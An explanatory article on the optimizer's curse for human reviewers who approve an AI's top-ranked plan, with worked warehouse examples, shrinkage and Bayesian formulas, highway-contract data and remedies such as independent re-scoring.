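# How much human reviewers should discount an AI's top-ranked recommendation, and whether they do

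## What the reviewer sees and what has to be decided

Many AI systems work out several answers to a request before showing a person any of them. When asked to plan a piece of work, such a system writes several plans, scores each one, and passes the highest-scoring plan to a reviewer, who decides whether it goes ahead. This saves the reviewer a lot of reading, but because the plan was chosen for its high score, that score will on average be too high, which limits how far the reviewer can rely on it. Statisticians have worked out how large the correction should be. Psychologists, and researchers who study doctors and investors, have looked at what people do with recommendations in practice.

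Each alternative is a *candidate plan*. Its *score* is the AI's estimate of how good it is, and its *true value* is how good it would be if someone carried it out. The *top-ranked plan* is the candidate with the highest score, and it is the one the reviewer reads.

### From many plans to one recommendation

*GRASP* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that drafts a general outline for the type of task, derives two to four strategies from the details of the particular job, and develops each strategy into a complete plan. It keeps the drafts separate so that a mistake in one does not spread to the others. A language model then reads each plan individually and scores it from 0 to 100 based on how likely it is to succeed and how closely it keeps to the constraints, and the system outputs the plan with the highest score. GRASP has no human reviewer, but adding one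 would take only an approval button at the end.

Other systems choose differently. In one set-up from *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), a model drafts two or four plans, calls itself again to pick one, and carries out only that one. Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes research hypotheses, ranks them by tournament. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), the system simulates debates between pairs of hypotheses, updates their Elo ratings (the kind chess players have) after each debate, develops the leaders further and sends the scientist a final report. Cursor, an AI code editor, lets users run several agents on one task. A judge then picks a winner and attaches a comment explaining why. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, cautions that debates, tournaments and reviewer agents all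 amount to one model grading another.

The pool of candidates can be far larger than four. Henley (2025) reports on a US Air Force test of AI in battle management in which two vendors' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is roughly 300 solutions per problem, more than any commander would read.

The reviewer comes in at the end and can approve, change or reject the plan. In the web agent of *Magentic-UI* (2025), the user can edit the steps directly and must press an accept button before anything runs. Strictly, the original score doesn't apply to an edited plan. The laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) shows a panel with two buttons, Approve and Deny. If the reviewer approves the proposal, the agent runs its experiments without asking for further approval. If the reviewer denies it, the agent can revise and resubmit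 it.

People vary in how closely they read at this point. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write before they change any code. Six described skimming, setting themselves a time limit or simply approving the plan. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or meant to inspect the result instead. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own networks. Felder and colleagues also cite a deployed coding system whose engineers approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated, a rate equally consistent with careless reviewing and with good plans.

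### What the approval screen leaves out

The laboratory panel shows which sample wells the agent may touch, the objective, the budget and the method. These fields are useful, but they don't show whether the agent wrote only one plan or picked this one out of fifty. The same is true of most approval screens, which usually leave out four facts.

The reviewer cannot see how many candidates there were, so a score of 90 looks the same whether it beat two rivals or three hundred. The spread of the scores is missing too, so the reviewer cannot tell whether the winner was far ahead or barely ahead of a dozen near-equals. The reviewer also cannot see the runners-up, one of which might have scored a point less and carried half the risk. Cursor is a partial exception because its users can apparently still open the losing runs, though one user complained on the company's forum that comparing them is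 difficult for a human reviewer.

The fourth missing fact, how accurate past scores turned out to be, is the hardest to supply because often nobody has it. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) point out in *What causes post-decision disappointment?* that few firms keep careful records of what they expected from their options. Even a firm with perfect records never learns the true value of the options it turned down. Their data come from 5,610 highway contracts in California. The state had all 32,619 bids on file, but final costs only for the contractors who did the work.

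Some organisations do test plans systematically. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best AI system's plans in a later test were viable, compared with 48% of human planners' plans. These figures show what a typical plan is like, but they don't help much with interpreting a plan's score. For that, a reviewer needs to know both the scores that plans received and what those plans then achieved.

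### A warehouse example

Suppose an AI proposes cost-saving plans for a warehouse and scores each by how much it predicts the plan will save, in thousands of dollars. A typical plan saves 100. The plans' true savings have a standard deviation of 30, and so do the scoring errors. Carrying out a plan takes money and staff time, so approval makes sense only if the expected saving is above 150. The AI presents its top-ranked plan, with a score of 180 and a page of sensible reasons.

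The *mean* is the ordinary average of the true savings across all the plans this AI might propose, which here is 100. The *standard deviation* measures how far values usually lie from their mean. If the savings follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of plans fall within one standard deviation of the mean, here between 70 and 130, and only about one plan in twenty would truly save more than 150.

A scoring error is the score minus the true value. *Noise* is error that by chance raises some plans' scores and lowers others', with no overall tendency in either direction. An *unbiased estimate* has errors that average to zero. The warehouse scores are unbiased. Before the ranking, a randomly chosen plan's score is as likely to be too low as too high. But the errors have a standard deviation of 30, so a plan that would save 100 will quite often score around 130 or 70.

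Asking the AI to score the same plan several times measures only part of the noise. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) separates error that varies from one judgement to the next from error that an evaluator repeats every time. Repeated scoring does not reveal the second kind, because a judge that ranks the same bad plan first every time shows no scatter. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds in two fairly small language models that generated 128 solutions to each problem and then graded their own work. Repeated grading made the rankings steadier, but some wrong solutions still ranked above right ones. By extrapolation, they estimated that lasting errors make up 91% to 99% of all ranking error once the models have graded often enough. The 30 in the warehouse example therefore has to include both the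 error that changes between scorings and any lasting misjudgement of a particular plan.

### The best of the candidates, or good enough to approve

A reviewer looking at the warehouse plan might be asking whether it is the best of the candidates (the *ranking question*) or whether it is good enough to carry out at this cost (the *approval question*).

The ranking question can often be answered without correcting the scores. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, explain why for A/B tests, in which a company tries several versions of something and keeps the one that performs best. They define *regret* as what the company loses by keeping a version other than the truly best one. Regret depends only on which version the company keeps, not on that version's estimated performance. To limit regret, they recommend using the uncorrected averages whenever the versions really differ.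 Likewise, in the warehouse case, if every score is equally error-prone, a sensible correction pulls them all towards 100 by the same proportion, so the top plan stays on top.

Some candidates may be much harder to score than others, and correcting the estimates can then change the ranking. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give an example with twenty options. Ten have true values that vary widely (a standard deviation of 4) and fairly accurate estimates (errors of 1). The other ten differ little in true value (1) but have very inaccurate estimates (errors of 10). The best option is most likely in the first group, but the highest estimate is most likely in the second. An AI that compares a new shelf layout with an untried robot fleet could face this problem, and its estimates would then need to be corrected before the options are ranked.

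The top-ranked plan can also be the wrong one. In experiments by Buvanesh and colleagues, even the best method of scoring picked a correct solution 14.3 percentage points less often, on average, than the pool contained one. Subtracting a fixed amount from the winner's score would not have narrowed this gap, but better scoring would have.

The size of the number matters for the approval question because the reviewer is comparing it with a fixed hurdle. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem with choosing the best-looking option is that a naive estimate of its value is too optimistic, not that the choice is bad. Suppose the warehouse AI overstated every plan by 20. The ranking would not change, but a plan worth 140 would score 160 on average and seem to clear the hurdle. A ranking also produces a winner even when every option is poor, and the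 process that picks the winner may not account for cost. According to Cursor's forum, its judge checks that solutions are correct but does not specifically optimise for their cost.

Berman and colleagues describe the business version of the approval question. A company already has a well-tuned web page and needs a good estimate of how much the best new design improves on it, to decide whether the gain justifies the expense of switching. They note that the usual corrections make this estimate less biased but also more variable. Sometimes it becomes so variable that the company can no longer say with confidence that the new design is worth having, which can lead a manager to turn down a good option.

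When the AI has written only one plan, the reviewer avoids this problem if the plan comes straight to them, but not if it first had to pass a threshold. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the effect for systems that propose changes to themselves. In its example, a single change would do harm of size *e*, and the system measures the change's effect with unbiased noise whose standard deviation is also *e*. The measurement is right on average, but the system accepts the change only when the measured effect is positive, and in those cases the measurement is too high by about 1.53*e* on average. The same effect can arise when an agent keeps revising a plan until it scores above some threshold and only then shows it to a person.

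### Two meanings of discounting

People who say that a reviewer "discounts" an AI's recommendation can mean two quite different things. One is a correction to the score. The *selection discount* is the amount a reviewer should take off because the plan won its place by scoring high, and it moves the estimate towards the value of a typical plan. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give the standard formula for bell-shaped values and errors. Once any constant bias is gone, it comes to

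$$\text{corrected estimate} = \text{typical value} + r \times (\text{score} - \text{typical value})$$

where *r* is the *reliability* of the scores, the share of their variation that comes from real differences between plans. It runs from 0, when the scores are pure noise, to 1, when they are perfect.

The other meaning comes from psychology and concerns a person who already has an opinion. Such a person hears some advice and moves towards it, usually only part of the way. The *weight on advice* is the fraction of the distance covered:

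$$\text{final estimate} = \text{own first estimate} + w \times (\text{advice} - \text{own first estimate})$$

People who discount advice in this sense have a low *w*. They stay close to their initial judgment, often closer than the quality of the advice justifies.

The two formulas have the same shape, which may be part of why people confuse them, but they pull the estimate towards different points. In the warehouse example, the selection discount moves the estimate from 180 towards 100, whoever the reviewer is. Low weight on advice keeps the estimate near the reviewer's own initial guess. If that guess was 120 and the weight on advice is a quarter, the final estimate is 135, well below the score, and it looks as though the reviewer has allowed for selection. If the guess was 200, the same weight gives a final estimate of 195, so a reviewer who has largely ignored the AI expects more from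 the plan than the AI's score suggests. The two adjustments move towards the same point only if the reviewer's own guess was exactly 100.

A reviewer who settles on a figure below the AI's score may therefore have made no allowance for selection. To find out, a researcher would need to know what the reviewer thought of the plan before seeing the score, and whether the figure changes once the reviewer learns that the AI ranked the plan first among many.

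## Why the highest score is too high on average

*The Optimizer's Curse*, a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University, gave the effect its name. It opens with an executive whose team of analysts recommends an innovative investment and expects it to earn a great deal. Their work seems fair and unbiased, yet the executive feels a little sceptical. Smith and Winkler conclude that the scepticism is justified, even if the analysts have made no mistakes and have nothing to gain from exaggerating. Analysts normally recommend the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of several estimates is too high on average.

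K. C. Brown pointed out in a short 1974 note that forecasts for the investment projects a firm adopts will seem overoptimistic, because the firm never adopts projects with low forecasts. Harrison and March (1984) wrote about *postdecision surprise*, the difference between what an option turns out to be worth and what the decision maker expected. Smith and Winkler, who cite both earlier works, proved that this surprise is unpleasant on average for anyone who picks the option with the highest of several unbiased estimates, and they proposed shrinkage as the remedy. They also suggested that such disappointments may help explain why executives distrust analyses.

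### Three plans of equal value

Suppose an AI scores three plans whose true values are all zero. The scores have independent, bell-shaped errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A plan chosen before scoring will score below zero half the time, but the top-ranked plan scores below zero only if all three do, which happens one time in eight.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for this case. The top score averages 0.85, so the overstatement is 85% of the standard deviation of the errors. It rises to 103% with four plans and 154% with ten. Russell and Norvig use the same example in their textbook on artificial intelligence. The blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes their statement that the overstatement for thirty options is about twice the standard deviation.

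The highest score is too high on average even though each plan's score is unbiased. An unbiased score is right on average for a plan named beforehand, but the top-ranked plan is picked because its score is the highest, and an error in a plan's favor helps put it there. This can look like a contradiction, and a reader of Gelman's post on the subject thought at first that it broke a basic rule of probability.

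The warehouse example shows the same thing. Plans that would truly save $140,000 get an average score of $140,000, because the scoring is unbiased. But plans that score $180,000 would truly save only $140,000 on average, because plans worth about $140,000 are much more common than plans worth $180,000 or more, and a fair number of them are overestimated by chance.

Bell curves make the arithmetic easier, but the result doesn't depend on them. Ben-Haim gives a proof that takes two steps. Call the top-ranked plan *T* and the plan with the highest true value *B*. Then

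$$\text{score}(T) - \text{value}(T) \;\ge\; \text{score}(T) - \text{value}(B) \;\ge\; \text{score}(B) - \text{value}(B)$$

The first step holds because no plan has a higher true value than *B*, and the second because no plan has a higher score than *T*. The right-hand side is the scoring error of *B*, which averages zero because the choice of *B* doesn't depend on the scores. The left-hand side is the overstatement, so the overstatement must average zero or more. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö add that the average is strictly above zero whenever *T* and *B* might be different plans.

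### How large the overstatement is

Real candidates differ in true value, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. To find out how much, suppose that the candidates' true values and errors are independent and follow bell curves, and that all are equally hard to score. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the scores, *r* their reliability, and *e*<sub>N</sub> the average of the highest of *N* draws from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

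The top score then averages the typical value plus *s* × *e*<sub>N</sub>. A plan's expected true value lies only a fraction *r* of the way from the typical value to its score, so the true value of the top-ranked plan averages the typical value plus *r* × *s* × *e*<sub>N</sub>. The overstatement is the difference between the two:

$$\text{overstatement} = (1 - r) \times s \times e_N$$

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral behind *e*<sub>N</sub>. For the highest draw it comes to

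$$e_N = N \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, \Phi(x)^{N-1} \, \phi(x) \, dx$$

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw falls below *x*. A particular draw at *x* is the highest only if the other *N* − 1 draws all fall below *x*, and the formula multiplies by *N* because any of the draws could be the highest. The integral has no simple general solution, but a computer can evaluate it easily. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the results for up to 200 draws and gives a good approximation for larger numbers.

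In the warehouse example, the true savings and the errors each have a standard deviation of 30. The standard deviation of the scores is therefore √(30² + 30²), or about 42.4, and the reliability is 900/1,800, or 0.5.

| Candidate plans | *e*<sub>N</sub> | Average top score | Average true value of that plan | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 124 | 112 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 136 | 118 | 18 |
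| 5 | 1.16 | 149 | 125 | 25 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 179 | 140 | 40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 206 | 153 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 238 | 169 | 69 |

(Because of rounding, a score minus a true value is sometimes one off the overstatement beside it.)

More search does find better plans. If the scoring errors are random and not something that plans can exploit, the top-scoring plan of 20 is worth 15 more than the top-scoring plan of 5. But its score is 30 higher. With a reliability of 0.5, only half of any rise in the top score reflects a better plan.

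The overestimate matters because a plan is worth carrying out only if its true value reaches the hurdle of 150. With 5 candidates, the average top score is just below 150, so a reviewer who takes scores at face value will reject about half of the AI's recommendations. With 20 candidates, the average top score is 179 but the average true value is only 140, so the same reviewer will approve almost every recommendation, and the plans will on average fall short of the hurdle. Under the formula, the average top score clears the hurdle while the average true value falls short when there are 6 to 66 candidates. With 67 or more, the top-ranked plan is on average worth carrying out, though its score is still too high. The best of 100 candidates, for example, has an average score of 206 and an average true value of 153.

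A longer search also makes the winner less likely to be the best plan in the pool. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a formula for two candidates, which in the warehouse example yields a 75% chance that the better plan gets the higher score. In simulations on the same page, the chance that the best plan wins falls to about 50% with six candidates and keeps falling as the pool grows. Searching longer is still worthwhile because the winner's average true value keeps rising, and a plan that is nearly the best of a hundred will usually beat the best of five.

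### What makes it larger or smaller

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. In the warehouse, going from 5 candidates to 20 adds 15 to the overstatement, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about the same. The value of *e*<sub>N</sub> never exceeds √(2 ln *N*), which is about 5.3 for a million candidates.

The accuracy of the scoring has a much stronger effect. With 20 candidates, halving the standard deviation of the errors from 30 to 15 lowers the average top score from 179 to 163 and raises the plan's average true value from 140 to 150, so the overstatement shrinks from 40 to about 13. Reaching a true value of 150 without reducing the errors would take 67 candidates, and the overstatement would grow to 50. If the standard deviation instead doubles to 60, the average top score rises to 225 while the true value falls to 125. Because the noisier scorer gives a higher score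 to a worse plan, a reviewer who compares two AI systems by the scores of their recommendations could easily prefer the wrong one.

The overstatement also depends on how close the candidates are in true value. Smith and Winkler regard exact equality as in a sense the worst case, because even perfect scores could not then distinguish the plans. They took three plans with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, kept the errors at one, and found that the overstatement shrank as Δ grew. The figures they printed were wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007) issued a correction after Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out a mistake, which they traced to their simulation.

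| Separation (Δ) | Chance that the best plan scores highest | Overstatement as printed in 2006 | Corrected overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The original numbers still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes, and they make the problem look much easier to avoid than it is. At a separation of 1.0, the AI picks the right plan nearly three times out of four, but the top score is still too high by more than half a standard deviation on average. Part of this excess comes from cases where the wrong plan wins. The right plan's winning scores are also too high on average, because it often fails to win when an error lowers its score.

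An AI that writes twenty small variations on one idea will therefore overestimate its top choice by more, on average, than one that writes twenty quite different plans, if both score equally accurately. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) works out the extreme case, in which several equally good models each accumulate a total score over a series of tests. Any lead is then due entirely to selection. Each new test adds a "selection premium" to the leader's expected total, and this premium is largest when the models' totals are level and close to zero when one is far ahead.

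So far the errors have been independent, but in practice they often aren't. Smith and Winkler give the example of an oil company comparing several ways to develop a field. Every estimate relies on the same figure for how much oil the field holds, so if that figure is too high, all the estimates are too high. The warehouse plans might also all rely on one forecast of next year's orders.

Two equally good plans might each have a score that is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal chances. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high three times out of four, and the top score is too high by 5 on average. If the two errors are always the same, the top score is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overstatement is zero. Picking the top score favours overestimates only when the errors differ between plans. If half the variance of the warehouse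 errors came from the shared forecast, the overstatement with 20 candidates would be about 23 instead of 40. A bad forecast could still make the top score too high or too low on any one occasion.

Correlation between the true values, by contrast, makes the highest score more of an overestimate, as Vilkkumaa and Liesiö note. If all the plans do well in a busy year and badly in a slow one, they differ less from one another than their overall spread suggests, so the errors have more influence on which one comes first.

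Selection can also happen many times within a single plan. Gelman and two colleagues, working independently of Smith and Winkler, published a paper in 2007 on decisions that depend on which of several situations arises. The planner picks the better-looking of two options for each situation, then averages over the situations to value the whole plan. If the two options are always equally good and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of one, the chosen option looks 0.56 better than it is, on average. Averaging over fifty situations would mostly cancel ordinary errors, but it doesn't reduce this one, because picking the better-looking option favors overestimates in every situation.

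### Selection and bias in highway contracts

In practice, all the scores may also be too high, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this bias from the effect of selecting the top score. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö add a constant bias of 0.5 to the case of equally good plans whose scores have errors with a standard deviation of one. With four plans, the top score is then too high by 1.53 on average, and selection accounts for 1.03 of that. With ten plans, selection accounts for three-quarters of the total.

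Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's California highway data give an idea of how much of the error in real decisions comes from selection. The state mostly awards each contract to the lowest bidder, so here selection makes the winning estimate too low. The winning bids came to $24.88 billion and the work cost $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion, or 11%. To separate the effect of selection from any general bias in the bids, they used 131 contracts with only one bid, where there was nothing to select between. They concluded that bids in general were about 2.7% too low. This bias accounted for 24% of the overrun and selection for 67%, with the rest unexplained.

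The ranges around these figures are wide, from 49% to 82% for selection and from 0% to 45% for bias. The model also assumes that the bidders' errors are independent, which is doubtful because they all priced the same list of quantities drawn up by the state's engineers. A job that needed more asphalt than the engineers had expected would have cost more whoever won. Shared errors like this would make selection's share of the overrun smaller than 67%, though it could still be large.

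Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also show how easily an organisation could miss the effect. They simulated 100 decisions in which bias caused 44% of the disappointment. But when they ran a standard regression on only the chosen options, as people often do in practice, all of the disappointment appeared to come from bias. A company that checks its AI's scores only against the plans it carried out could likewise conclude that the AI exaggerates every plan, when much of the gap between scores and results comes from looking only at chosen plans.

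### Auctions and thresholds

The optimizer's curse is easy to confuse with the *winner's curse*, which comes from auctions. Suppose several oil companies bid for a tract of land after each estimates the value of its oil, which is worth the same to all of them. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner is likely to be the one that most overestimated the oil's value, and it may well pay too much. One of Gelman's readers recalled a version with building contractors, in which the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost of the job and loses money on it. Gelman agreed that the mathematics is similar.

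The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse differ in who makes the estimates and who can adjust them. In an auction, many rivals estimate the value of one thing, the winner bears the loss, and a bidder who understands the problem can bid below its own estimate. When an AI ranks plans, one scorer estimates the value of many things and has no rivals. The California contracts are an example of the optimizer's curse because the state paid for the overruns. If the contractors had been held to their bids, they would have paid, and it would have been a winner's curse. The names don't help much in practice, since people who write about A/B tests often use "winner's curse" for both.

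*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes a third related effect. A *satisficer* accepts any option that is good enough, without looking for the best, and so overvalues the option it accepts. A system that adopts any change to itself that measures well overvalues those changes in the same way. Marks considers this the most general of the three effects. Brown's firm, which adopts only projects with good forecasts, is an early example.

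Suppose the warehouse AI writes a single plan and shows it to the reviewer only if it scores above 150. About one plan in eight passes. The plans that pass have an average score of 171, but their average true value is 135, which is below the cutoff.

If the AI keeps writing new plans until one passes, the passing plan's average score and average worth stay the same however many attempts it takes. They do change with the threshold. At a threshold of 200, fewer than one plan in a hundred passes, and those that do score 214 on average but are worth 157. They are good enough to carry out, but their scores now overstate their worth by an average of 57, up from 35.

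## How to calculate the discount

Suppose the warehouse reviewer receives a plan that scores 179, the average for the best of 20. Before comparing it with the hurdle of 150, the reviewer should shrink the score with the formula from the opening section:

$$\text{best estimate} = \text{typical value} + r \times (\text{score} - \text{typical value})$$

A typical plan saves 100 and the scores have a reliability of 0.5, so the best estimate for a plan that scored 79 above typical is 100 + 0.5 × 79, or about 140. This is below the hurdle, although the plan's original score was well above it.

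The formula is Bayes' rule applied to bell curves. It starts from a *prior*, a description of how true values vary before anyone has seen a score. Combining the prior with a score gives a *posterior*, the range of values that remain plausible for this particular plan. Smith and Winkler recommended doing this for every option and then choosing the one with the highest posterior mean. The reliability comes from two variances (a variance is the square of a standard deviation):

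$$r = \frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

In the warehouse example, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 21, so the plan still has roughly a three-in-ten chance of saving more than 150. A reviewer can also adjust the hurdle instead of the score. A plan needs a score of 200 for its best estimate to reach 150. The formula raises scores below 100. A plan that scores 80 is probably worth about 90, since a score that low probably includes some bad luck.

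### Scores with different amounts of error

Shrinking every score toward the average by the same proportion doesn't change the ranking. But some plans are harder to score than others, and their scores should shrink more, which can change the ranking. Suppose the plans' true values average 100, with a standard deviation of 30. The AI gives an untried robot fleet a score of 179, with a standard error of 60, and a new shelf layout a score of 160, with a standard error of 30. The reliability of the robot score is 900/(900 + 3,600), or 0.2, so it shrinks to about 116. The reliability of the shelf score is 0.5, so it shrinks to 130, and the shelf layout moves into first place. The robot fleet would have needed a score of 250 to tie.

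A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated the same point with a puzzle. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each is labeled with an estimate of how many. One label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine can be wrong by up to 19 either way, and the highest of them reads 60. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of those nine boxes, so the box marked 50 holds the most.

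*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule in this form to online experiments at Meta, where each experiment has its own standard error and so its own reliability. For an AI's plans to be ranked properly, the AI would have to report an honest standard error for each score. If it reported the same error for the robots as for the shelves, the robots' score would shrink to 140 and they would rank first.

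### Whether the number of candidates matters

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid argued that a Bayesian often doesn't need to know how many candidates there were, even though the average overstatement grows with that number. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, explains the argument and tests it by simulation.

If the reviewer knows the typical value, the spread of true values and the size of the errors, a score of 179 shrinks to 140 whether the plan beat four others or a thousand. A wider search makes the top score more of an overestimate by making it higher, but the formula already subtracts more from higher scores. It subtracts about 25 from the top score among 5 plans, which averages 149, and about 53 from the top score among 100, which averages 206. Subtracting more because more plans were searched would correct for the search twice.

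Senn's simulation gave ten imaginary drugs true effects with a standard deviation of 1 and added errors with a standard deviation of 2, which makes the reliability 0.2. In 500 runs Senn picked one drug at random, and in another 500 the drug with the highest measured effect. The winners had much higher measurements, but when Senn fitted a straight line predicting the true effect from the measured one, the slope was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. Senn explains that anyone who can write down the prior already knows the whole population of true effects, so the nine losing drugs, which are a sample from that population, add no information.

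Reviewers seldom know that much. Chemists often test a family of similar compounds together, and Senn points out that they may not know beforehand whether the family is a good one. The losing compounds then help, because they show how good the family is. The same could happen with warehouse plans if half of the variance in savings came from differences between sites and half from differences between plans for one site. Suppose the top plan scores 179 and the other 19 average 90. The site is probably a poor one, and Senn's formula gives an estimate of 123 for the top plan. If the other 19 average 140, the estimate is 151 and the plan just clears the hurdle. With only one rival, the estimate would be 136 if the rival scored 90 and 142 if it scored 140, because one score is weak evidence about a site. The estimate here therefore depends on both the number of candidates and their scores. Analyses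 with two levels like this are called hierarchical, and Gelman notes that both the 2006 paper and the one from Gelman's own group a year later use them.

The number of plans compared also matters to a reviewer who sees no score and knows only that the plan ranked first. In the original warehouse example, the best of 2 plans is worth 112 on average and the best of 100 is worth 153. Without the score or the number of plans, the reviewer can conclude only that the plan is probably better than a typical one.

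If reviewers deduct a flat percentage, like the "haircut" that investors take off the tested returns of a trading strategy, the right percentage also depends on the number of candidates. In the warehouse, it is on average 10% of the top score with 2 candidates, 17% with 5, 22% with 20 and 29% with 1,000. A reviewer who settled on 22% when the AI drafted 20 plans would deduct too little once it began drafting 1,000. That deduction would also take 22 off a score of 100, which needs no correction.

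Mudd and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a good prior needs no further adjustment for selection when a company tests many different changes and keeps those that do well, but does need one when the company tests a single change repeatedly and looks only at the tests that went well. Similarly, suppose an AI scored one plan ten times and reported the highest score. With independent errors of 30, that score would be too high by 46 on average, however good the plan was, and shrinking it as if it were a single ordinary score would not reduce it enough. The AI should report the average of the ten scores instead.

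### Finding the reliability

Calculating the discount requires estimates of the typical value, the spread and the errors. The scores of all the candidates, including the rejected ones, are a good place to start. In the warehouse example, their variance is 1,800, which combines real differences with error. If an estimate of the error variance is available from another source, subtracting it leaves the variance of the true values. A single batch of 20 gives only a rough answer, so it helps to pool many batches. The variance of one batch could easily come out at 1,200 or 2,400, and with an error variance of 900 those figures imply reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.63.

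Scoring the same plans repeatedly measures only the variance of the error that changes from one scoring to the next. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that 91% to 99% of ranking error persists, so repeated scoring could miss most of it. If only a tenth of the error variance in the warehouse changed between scorings, an analyst relying on repeats would put the reliability at 0.95 and shrink 179 to 175.

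A record of past plans' scores and outcomes is a much better basis for the discount. The analyst plots outcomes against scores and fits a straight line. The slope estimates the reliability, and the line gives the best estimate of the outcome for any new score, with any constant bias already removed. Luck in the outcomes makes the slope less certain but doesn't push it up or down.

Most organisations have outcomes only for the plans they carried out, but they can still use these to calculate the discount. In Senn's first simulation, the slope was the same for winners as for random picks. When Senn repeated it with families of similar drugs, the lines for the two groups differed. Even then, a line fitted to past winners is right for future winners, as long as the AI keeps searching in the same way. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö found that such regressions confuse selection with bias. That matters for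 explaining why outcomes disappoint, but a reviewer who only wants a forecast doesn't need the explanation.

Human vetoes are harder to deal with. If earlier reviewers rejected plans for reasons that the AI had missed, the plans they approved will have turned out better than the scores alone would predict. A line fitted to those plans will overestimate how well a plan that nobody has examined will turn out.

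Some scores need no shrinking. A computer that checks a mathematical proof step by step either accepts it or doesn't, so the result has a reliability of 1 as a measure of whether the proof is valid. A proof that passes is equally valid even if the AI discarded a million failed attempts first. The discount for error is zero only for what the checker covers. The checker doesn't test whether the theorem is the one the user wanted proved, and an AI's estimate of how useful the theorem will be needs shrinking like any other score.

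### Errors that all the candidates share

If the warehouse plans all rely on the same overly optimistic order forecast, every score rises by a similar amount. The ranking and the spread of the scores stay the same, so an analyst who estimates reliability from the spread won't detect the error, and the estimate will still be too high after shrinkage.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, by Litao Hu of Meta and Yutong Tang of Microsoft, includes a formula for this case. It corrects the plan's lead over its own batch and the batch's lead over typical plans separately:

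$$\text{best estimate} = \text{typical value} + a \times (\text{score} - \text{batch average}) + b \times (\text{batch average} - \text{typical value})$$

If the warehouse has 20 candidates and half of the error variance is shared, *a* is 0.67 and *b* is 0.09. The reviewer can believe about two-thirds of the winner's lead over its rivals but only 9% of the batch's lead over ordinary plans, because when a whole batch looks unusually good, the most likely reason is a bad forecast.

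Strong rivals therefore lower the best estimate for the winner here, although they raised it when the plans shared a good site. The table gives this estimate for a plan that scores 179 against 19 others.

| What the candidates have in common | Others average 90 | Others average 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 140 | 140 |
| Half the variance of their true values | 123 | 151 |
| Half the variance of their errors | 156 | 128 |

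The analyst needs outcomes from several batches, or a second forecast that doesn't depend on the first, to tell which row applies. One batch of scores isn't enough, because a good site and an optimistic forecast both raise the average.

### Scoring the winner again

The other approach is to score the chosen plan again, using data or a judge that played no part in choosing it. If the new errors are unbiased and independent of the old ones, the selection doesn't inflate the new score. In the warehouse example, new scores for the top-scoring of 20 plans would average 140, which is also the average true value of plans chosen this way. The reviewer can use the new score without knowing the typical value or the reliability.

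The error in a single fresh score has a standard deviation of 30, compared with 21 for an estimate made by shrinking the original score with the right inputs. A reviewer who has those inputs gets the best estimate by combining the typical value, the original score and the fresh one. In the warehouse example, all the variances are equal, so the best estimate is the plain average of the three. If the plan scored 179 at first and 110 the second time, the estimate is (100 + 179 + 110)/3, or about 130, and its error has a standard deviation of 17.

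The new score's errors must be independent of the first score's errors. A second scoring that uses the same order forecast repeats the forecast's error, and a second opinion from the same language model may repeat that model's misjudgement of the plan. The reviewer also has to accept the new score whatever it is. If the AI re-scores its top plan and switches to the runner-up whenever the result is disappointing, it is selecting by score again, which favours plans whose errors happen to raise their scores.

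*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) reports that cross-fitting, a common remedy for overly optimistic estimates, can make them worse. Li studied rules for spending a limited budget, such as making a special offer to the 20% of customers most likely to respond. Companies estimate from past data what such a rule would have earned, and the estimate is too high if they built the rule from the same data. Cross-fitting divides the data into parts and makes the predictions for each part with a model trained on the others. Li found that cross-fitting only the model that predicts customers' responses, while still building the rule from all the data, made the estimate even more optimistic than not cross-fitting at all.

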